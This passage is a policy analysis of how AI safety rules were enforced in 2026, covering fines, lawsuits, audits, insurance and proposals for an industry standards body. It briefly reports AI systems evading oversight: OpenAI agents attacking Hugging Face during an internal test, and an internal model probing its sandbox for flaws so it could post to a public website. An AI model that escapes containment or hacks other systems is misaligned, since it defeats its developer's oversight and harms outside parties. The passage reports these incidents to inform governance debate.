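The table has two rows for the EU because the Act bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's annual turnover would be $5.6 billion at the rate of its third quarter of 2025, and $68 billion at the rate of its latest quarter. A fine based on an earlier year would do much less to deter a company that grows this fast. If the relevant year is the one before the decision, as in EU competition cases, a slower investigation could produce a larger fine.

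The state fines are too small to influence decisions about release dates. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would deter Anthropic only from breaches that brought a release forward by less than three hours. New York's original $30 million fine would have deterred breaches that gained up to about three days. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, but a court would have to find 65 of them in one release for the fines to match the assumed gain.

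The same fines could still make companies publish required documents. If writing a missing risk summary costs $200,000 and delays nothing, a company would save money by writing it once the chance of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million exceeds 20%. The state laws are therefore better suited to enforcing norms of disclosure than norms of restraint.

Fines are less well suited to making a company report its own incidents. Suppose reporting an incident would lead to investigations and delays costing $50 million, while a company caught hiding it would bear those costs plus a $1 million fine. Hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery exceeds 98%. The EU partly addresses this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further and shielding reporting companies from sanctions, as aviation regulators do.

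The maximum EU fines look large enough to deter developers, but authorities often impose less than the maximum. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the larger amount, the break-even probability would rise from 3% to 32%. The Commission's power to restrict a model may be a stronger deterrent, because a developer could lose its head start before it received a fine.

This calculation leaves out bad publicity, legal fees and managers' sense of duty. A small fine might also deter other developers, as it did among the American paper mills, but those mills could see competitors being fined, while AI developers have yet to see California punish anyone under SB 53.

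### An alleged breach of SB 53

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. OpenAI promised in the framework to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of their risk tiers.

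OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the new document explained how its practices met particular legal requirements. The older framework covers some of the same dangers, including cybersecurity, for which OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level.

That defence is weakest on loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework. The omission looks, on the published record, like a breach of the duty either to follow the framework or to report on it. A court could still accept that the two frameworks together met OpenAI's obligations.

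The case shows how SB 53 can make misconduct easier to detect. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that companies can choose their rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". An outside group with no special access could compare the framework with the model reports and find something missing, though it could not have checked whether OpenAI did the assessments well.

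It is less clear that detection leads to punishment. Attorney General Rob Bonta was already investigating the Hugging Face attack and monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). But when he sued the company in November, he relied on other laws. He may still bring a case over the missing tiers. Until he does, a rival could reasonably conclude that a visible gap in its paperwork will lead to a critical article and perhaps nothing more. Even if a court found three violations and imposed the maximum fine for each, OpenAI would pay only $3 million.

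### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). The complaint's heading cites two older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. The law on public nuisance lets officials act against conditions that endanger a community, and the state wants to apply it to how OpenAI tests dangerous models.

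The Hugging Face attack triggered no disclosure duty under California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if its behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI adds that the internal model mainly responsible for the attack may have been trained with too little computing power to qualify as a frontier model.

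The older laws may also cost OpenAI more than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would match the maximum penalty for one breach of SB 53, and 26,000 would cancel the $65 million gain in the earlier example. ChatGPT has far more than 26,000 users in California, though the state would have to persuade the court to count each one as a violation.

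The state is also asking for an injunction and for abatement (an order to end the nuisance). These could matter more than a fine, because if a court required better containment before OpenAI could resume certain tests, the company would lose time to its rivals. However, the state would first have to win on a fairly new theory, since nuisance law developed around things like pollution and blocked roads.

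Bonta sued about four months after the attack, which is quick compared with the emissions cases, but OpenAI had already released its next major model by then. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and by refusing to describe every incident it knew about. If this is true, the company made punishment less certain as well as slower. OpenAI has publicly objected to the suit, but its formal answer was not due before mid-December because defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer it in court.

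It is also unclear how criminal law applies to AI developers. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a plausible case that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies when a company's agents break into other people's systems. But courts would have to decide whether the company intended something its software did unexpectedly. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins. The threat of prosecution would influence managers whom a corporate fine barely affects.

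### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August, a month after the attack became public, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI had once opposed the law, and Constantin reports that it was the first major developer to ask for changes. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and strengthen protections against models getting around a developer's internal security.

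OpenAI may have learned from the attack that the law had a gap. It was also under investigation, so it had reason to look cooperative and to influence any new rules. It may also have had a competitive motive, because it had paused a large training run after the attack, and a law that made its rivals take similar precautions would reduce its disadvantage. As in the two-firm example, each company could sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone.

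OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An agent that took over OpenAI's own systems would apparently not count. LawAI instead recommends that developers report any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls, launches a cyberattack by itself or disrupts critical infrastructure, even if it causes no harm. Such events are easier to recognise than a "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI also wants developers to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, so that they cannot avoid reporting them by failing to look for them.

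In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom went beyond OpenAI's request. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider a broader definition of reportable incidents, independent checks of companies' safety documents and a verified "kill switch" for frontier models. OpenAI's request may have made it politically easier to tighten the law, but the order cites both the hacking incidents and calls from across the industry for regulation, so we cannot tell how much the request contributed.

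### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The most expensive sanction of 2026 came from the US Commerce Department, which used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice. Yet an executive order issued the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine models up to 30 days before release.

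If the withdrawal had cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for those 19 days, the company would have lost about $350 million at the third quarter's revenue rate, which was higher than June's. That is 350 times the maximum fine for a breach of SB 53, and the loss began immediately. A developer that faced a 19% chance of the same sanction for skipping a required assessment would have no reason to skip it for a $65 million gain.

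But a penalty deters a particular kind of conduct only if avoiding that conduct makes the penalty less likely. Let q be the probability that a developer is punished even though it takes care. Breaking the norm then pays when

g + V > (p − q) × F.

If a careless release has a 30% chance of leading to a $350 million loss and a careful one has no chance, carelessness costs $105 million on average. If the careful release has a 25% chance of the same loss, carelessness adds only $17.5 million to the average loss, which is less than the $65 million gain from it. A severe and quick penalty can therefore fail to deter carelessness if it falls on careful developers almost as often as on careless ones.

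The government's criteria were unclear, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers could conclude that they should avoid releasing very capable models, however good the safeguards, or that they should get officials' approval first. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which fits the second conclusion, though the request alone would explain the limit.

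The Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain over the company's limits on military use. LawAI reports that two of three appeals judges upheld the exclusion, even though they did not dispute another court's finding that Anthropic had acted without bad motives. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. There is no evidence that the Commerce Department acted for the same reason, but a rival watching both cases might decide that staying on good terms with the administration protects it better than careful testing does.

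### New practices or new paperwork

Companies published more safety documents as legal deadlines approached. xAI published a fuller framework in August 2025, the month EU obligations for general-purpose models began. Anthropic released a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, after SB 53 took effect but before the EU could impose fines.

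The timing suggests that the laws influenced what companies wrote, but companies could have written some of these documents for other reasons. Many had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit, and xAI was facing public criticism for being late.

There is much less evidence that the companies tested their models differently. OpenAI's new document seems to have had little effect on its model reports, which continued to follow the older framework. Anthropic published a justification when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, as SB 53 requires, but it was already explaining its policy changes before the law existed. Better evidence would be how long each company spent testing similar models, and how often the results delayed a release, before and after January 2026.

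The laws may still have changed who receives information. Developers must now send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which they previously shared only if they chose to. Some of these duties are also very new, and the EU had held its enforcement powers for only four months by December 2026, too short a time to expect a completed investigation. But until officials punish a breach or make a developer correct one, other companies have little reason to change their estimate of the risk of breaking the law.

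### Why enforceable promises may be weaker

A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. It can replace "we will test every model for loss of control" with "we will consider appropriate tests", and an aggressive legal department may do so even if the safety team objects. SB 53 is particularly vulnerable to this because it mainly requires a company to follow a document that the company itself writes and can change.

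This problem grows with the size of the fine. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of breaking a new promise, and a 50% chance of paying the maximum fine if it does. Under SB 53, the promise adds $50,000 to its expected costs, which is trivial for a frontier developer. With a maximum fine of $2.04 billion, it would add $102 million. Raising state penalties enough to deter serious breaches could also make companies much more cautious about what they promise.

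Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold back dangerous models less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and that timing fits this objection. But competition explains the new wording better, and other developers had tied their commitments to their rivals' conduct before California passed the law.

Companies can also protect themselves by keeping a modest document for regulators and a more ambitious one for the public. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a compliance framework separate from their main safety policy. Having two documents does not remove all the legal risk, because SB 53 forbids developers from making misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. But it could make it harder to tell which promises the state can enforce.

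AEI supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A modest promise that is enforceable may also be worth more than an ambitious one that the company can ignore. But mandatory transparency does not stop companies from all settling on the same low standard.

The EU limits the problem by imposing duties of its own. A developer cannot avoid the duty to assess systemic risks by leaving it out of its framework, though it can argue about how thorough the assessment must be. California may move in the same direction. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state set baseline standards for all developers, require independent testing, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.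 If these proposals became law, a developer could no longer lower the legal minimum by weakening its framework, and a shutdown could cost it far more than $1 million.

California's new AI rules are still proposals. Wolffe (2026) reported on 1 December, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, that lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned an order to help agencies prepare for them. A special session would let the new rules take effect immediately, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call one. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

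## Audits, industry bodies and conditional agreements

Neither an attorney general nor an EU unit with 36 staff can monitor every test a developer runs. Auditors, employees, insurers and industry bodies could do some of the monitoring, and developers could promise to hold back if their rivals do the same. A developer gains from a breach when the money saved plus the advantage over rivals exceeds the expected penalty, and each of these arrangements changes a different part of that comparison.

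| Device | What it changes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Chance of detection | Voluntary in the United States, with a federal bill pending |
| Whistleblower protection | Chance of detection | California protects some staff, and the EU has a confidential channel |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer pays for danger in advance | Academic proposal |
| Standards body | Size and speed of the penalty | Proposal with wide industry support |
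| Conditional agreement | Risk of being the only one to hold back | Public support from rivals, but no binding agreement |

### Audits and embedded evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

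| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
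| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year, so an auditor who depended on the company's own account would probably have missed its software. Even AAL-2 cannot rule out such a determined fraud, but it would make one harder because auditors could interview staff and examine training processes, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power.

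Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and an audit limited to released products would not have covered that test. Because developers change their systems constantly, an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true.

An audit deters a breach only if being caught has consequences for the developer. In the earlier example, a developer gained $30 million by skipping a test and faced a $100 million fine, so deterring it required a 30% chance of punishment. If audits raise the chance of discovery from 10% to 70%, and the regulator fines half of the firms it catches, the chance of punishment rises from 5% to 35%, which is enough. But with California's maximum fine of $1 million, the developer would still profit even if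 auditors caught every breach.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would audit companies more continuously. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal a "great idea" and said his company would follow Anthropic in adopting it. An embedded evaluator might have questioned OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July, but under a voluntary arrangement the company could have resumed anyway.

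### Employees who report breaches

Employees often know about a breach years before outsiders do. Roughly forty people knew about Volkswagen's software. If each had an independent 2% chance of telling a regulator, the chance that at least one would tell is 1 − 0.98^40, or 55%. At 5% each, it is 87%. Protecting employees from dismissal could therefore make detection much more likely, even if very few ever came forward.

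Real employees do not decide independently whether to disclose a secret, since they share managers and a culture. Volkswagen kept its secret for about nine years. A company can also respond by telling fewer people. If five people know and each has a 5% chance of disclosing, the probability that at least one does falls to 23%.

California's SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents, so it may not protect an engineer elsewhere in the company who learns of a breach. Wider protection would help more with deliberate breaches than with problems that staff have come to regard as normal.

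### When insurers would regulate well

Insurance can make a developer pay for the risk it creates before any disaster happens. In an earlier example, a developer with $50 billion in assets had no reason to spend $400 million on a precaution that would halve a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster.

If the law requires the developer to buy $200 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly the loss it expects, the premium is $2 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it. The precaution then saves more than it costs, as it would for any required cover above $80 billion. But as Shavell warned, the incentive disappears if the insurer cannot tell how careful the developer is.

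In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers reduce harm overall. Insurance always creates some moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers can counter it by setting deductibles, basing premiums on each client's risk, monitoring clients, or refusing cover to those that ignore safety standards. They can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Insurance improves safety if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

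Insurers can help only if there is a problem for them to correct, such as firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, a race for market share, overconfident founders or the prospect of a government bailout. Trout finds the most room for correction in catastrophes that hurt people other than a firm's customers, since customers already punish ordinary product failures. Insurers must also be able to correct the problem, which depends on the type of client, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works.

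Competition can distort the insurance market too. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged clients to meet requirements only on paper or to hide information. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (one owned by its policyholders), to cover a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Each developer would lose money if another had a disaster, so it would have a reason to care about the others' precautions. Trout also recommends that the law make this cover compulsory and ban "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to insure itself.

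Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. The proposal works only if an insurer can measure a danger that developers struggle to measure, and can raise perhaps $80 billion or more to cover it. None of the AI laws in California, New York or the EU requires such insurance.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

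Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, sets out how it would work:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above its thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public.
2. Developers voluntarily share these models for up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards.
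3. Developers help to design the first tests. Later the body writes its own and keeps them secret, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.
4. Once the tests have proved effective, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The fourth step matters most for deterrence. Until then, the body would have little power over a member that ignored it. Afterwards, a developer that skipped a precaution could lose its American launch immediately, instead of paying a fine years later. A careful developer would also lose less ground to its rivals, because every frontier developer would face the same review.

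FINRA is a mixed precedent. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports a former enforcement chief's view that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, though a consulting firm that works with lawyers in securities cases thought at least 13 deserved the label. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them mandatory, as well as independent audits.

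The plan had unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, a former White House AI official who has generally opposed technology regulation, thought it better than direct government control. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a similar body under the SEC. But the accord the White House announced in September relies on auditors and each company's own board instead of setting up such a body. Basu notes that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Amodei called it only "a start".

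### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would go further than the accord. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, frontier developers would have to register, publish a safety framework, report incidents and undergo annual outside audits. The bill covers developers with revenue above $50 million and has a separate tier for those above $5 billion.

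Licensed "independent verification organisations" would also assess the largest developers on a continuing basis, according to BillTrack50. They would judge whether a company's framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk, so a developer could not satisfy the law just by following a weak framework. Fathom, which campaigns for this approach, says the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate.

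The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could bring criminal charges and a civil penalty of up to $10 million. Anthropic earns that amount in about 80 minutes, so the suspension and the threat of prosecution would deter more than the civil penalty.

The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Developers would have one set of rules instead of several, but California might be unable to impose the stricter standards it is now considering. If the federal government then enforced its own rules weakly, the country could have less oversight than before.

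OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audit requirement, but has not endorsed all of it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. A few days earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for compulsory testing, incident reporting and evaluations before release, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

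### Agreements that bind only if rivals join

In the two-firm example, a firm earns $50 billion if both firms take care, $45 billion if both cut corners, and $20 billion if it takes care while its rival cuts corners. An unconditional promise to take care is therefore risky. A promise that takes effect only if the rival signs too is much safer, because if the rival refuses, the firm can still cut corners and earn $45 billion.

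A firm that signed would still be tempted to cheat. If it secretly broke the agreement while its rival kept it, it would earn $72 billion, $22 billion more than by complying. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $44 billion to deter it. If inspectors could instead block the release, leaving a firm they caught with nothing, a 31% chance of catching it would be enough. A conditional agreement therefore needs good inspection and the power to block a release more than it needs enormous fines. Anthropic's appendix on competitors has neither, since no rival has signed anything and Anthropic judges the evidence itself.

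*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), by Han and colleagues, uses their model of AI races to compare punishing unsafe developers with rewarding safe ones. In the model, punishment can slow down unsafe developers, but it can also suppress useful innovation when the risk is low. Rewards avoid that problem, and in several scenarios they make development both safe and faster. A government could reward careful developers by giving them priority for public contracts, though the effect would depend on how well it could identify them.

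*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022) models races in which developers can either make a binding agreement to act safely or go their own way. Other developers or an institution punish only those that break an agreement. This produced good outcomes in every short race studied, whereas punishing all risk-taking sometimes did harm. The result is encouraging for promises backed by penalties. But developers in the model sign when doing so benefits them, so too few may sign where most of the danger falls on outsiders.

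Private auditors need incentives of their own. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, models a market in which governments set safety targets and private regulators check that companies meet them. In this model, paying regulators only for the breaches they catch is a mistake, because companies learn to behave safely only when their regulator is thorough.

Suppose a thorough audit costs $2 million, and a quick one costs $500,000 but catches only 30% of breaches. If auditors earn a bounty of $10 million for each breach they find, the thorough auditor loses $2 million, because its clients behave and it finds nothing. The quick auditor's clients misbehave, and it makes $2.5 million on average. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. With a fee of $5 million, the thorough auditor would make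 $3 million, and the quick one would make $1 million on average if the government found every breach it missed.

The government therefore still has to do some checking. In this example, it must find at least 43% of the missed breaches, or quick audits remain more profitable. The FRONTIER Act's power to revoke licences could work similarly if officials regularly repeated some of the verifiers' tests.

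### The calls for a slowdown in September

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew public attention to the dangers of AI, and members of Congress were pressing for action less than two months before the midterm elections. On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier. He called on democratic governments and companies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress, and to seek a wider agreement with China.

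His rivals responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development, and said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair, thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning control over the rules meant to bind them.

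Seventeen days later, according to Basu, OpenAI announced a large set of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, despite having supported a slower pace.

### Pauses that cost something

OpenAI had already paused deployment of an internal model that found ways around its restrictions, as Kahn reported in July. In one case, the model spent an hour looking for flaws in its sandbox so it could post a result on a public website. OpenAI had also put a large training run on hold after the Hugging Face attack, as its technical report confirms.

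On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

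In its response to Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect on the danger, with the delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Other developers did not stop, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. The estimate measures only time gained, so the delay could still be worthwhile if it makes the next model safer or harder to steal.

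### Enforcement, alarm or commercial advantage?

Enforcement probably played a limited part in these decisions. OpenAI stopped training after an accident exposed a technical problem, which would have been reason to stop even without California's investigation. By September, no authority had fined a developer for breaking a safety norm. The threat of new laws mattered more. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

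Public alarm best explains why four rivals spoke on the same day. It explains Anthropic's delay less well, because the delay came more than two months later, after the elections.

Commercial motives are hard to rule out. A leader loses less from a delay than a company that is behind, and a trailing company gains if the leaders slow down, so every developer had some reason to endorse a slower pace. Anthropic also announced its delay after selling shares to the public, when the news could no longer lower the offer price. But OpenAI was level with Anthropic in late November, so Anthropic risked falling behind by delaying. A reader of Amodei's essay, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety, which is expensive too. Changed beliefs about risk therefore remain a plausible explanation for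 Anthropic's delay, although outsiders cannot test it without records of how the company decided.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If developers agreed to delay model releases, customers would have fewer models to choose from, and a court might treat the agreement like any other pact to limit output.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. A society of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress, not the engineers, had the authority to decide that competition was harmful. Developers who agreed among themselves that racing was too dangerous would face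 the same objection.

Developers can also slow down individually, as Anthropic did, or jointly ask Congress for a law. Shared methods for testing models are easier to defend than a shared release schedule. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, ABC News reported. Only an agreement about pace clearly needs government protection. Congress could provide that protection in a law that also supervised the agreement. Supervision matters because rivals can also cooperate to keep a standard low, as German carmakers did when they agreed on small AdBlue tanks.

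### Developers outside the agreement

Developers outside an agreement could catch up with those that slow down under it. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that Kahn describes as almost equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. He puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that length if Chinese developers did not slow down too.

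A rule about access to the American market would cover foreign companies that want American customers but not, as Kahn points out, a model that a government built for its own military. Governments would need a treaty to cover that. Amodei thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree, followed by shared tests before release, and that a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. He compares such a limit to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side with a deterrent. However, a training run is easier to hide than missiles, which inspectors could count.

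### Who pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on developers for income have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

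*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. In the experiment, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and whose work was rechecked by other inspectors. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. An AI standards body could assign auditors in the same way, but it would first need measurements as clear as those for pollution.

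### Rules that exclude small firms

Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. A $5 million annual audit would take 10% of revenue for a developer at the FRONTIER Act's $50 million threshold, but 0.1% for one with $5 billion in revenue. Leading developers might therefore support audits partly because audits keep newcomers out, as Sacks suspects.

Exemptions can reduce this problem. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and the FRONTIER Act sets different duties for developers of different sizes. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though, since a well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before it sold anything. A threshold based on capability would cover that company, and a public fund could help pay for its audit. Incumbents would still have an advantage if they wrote the tests, so it matters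 that Hassabis's standards body would eventually write its own.
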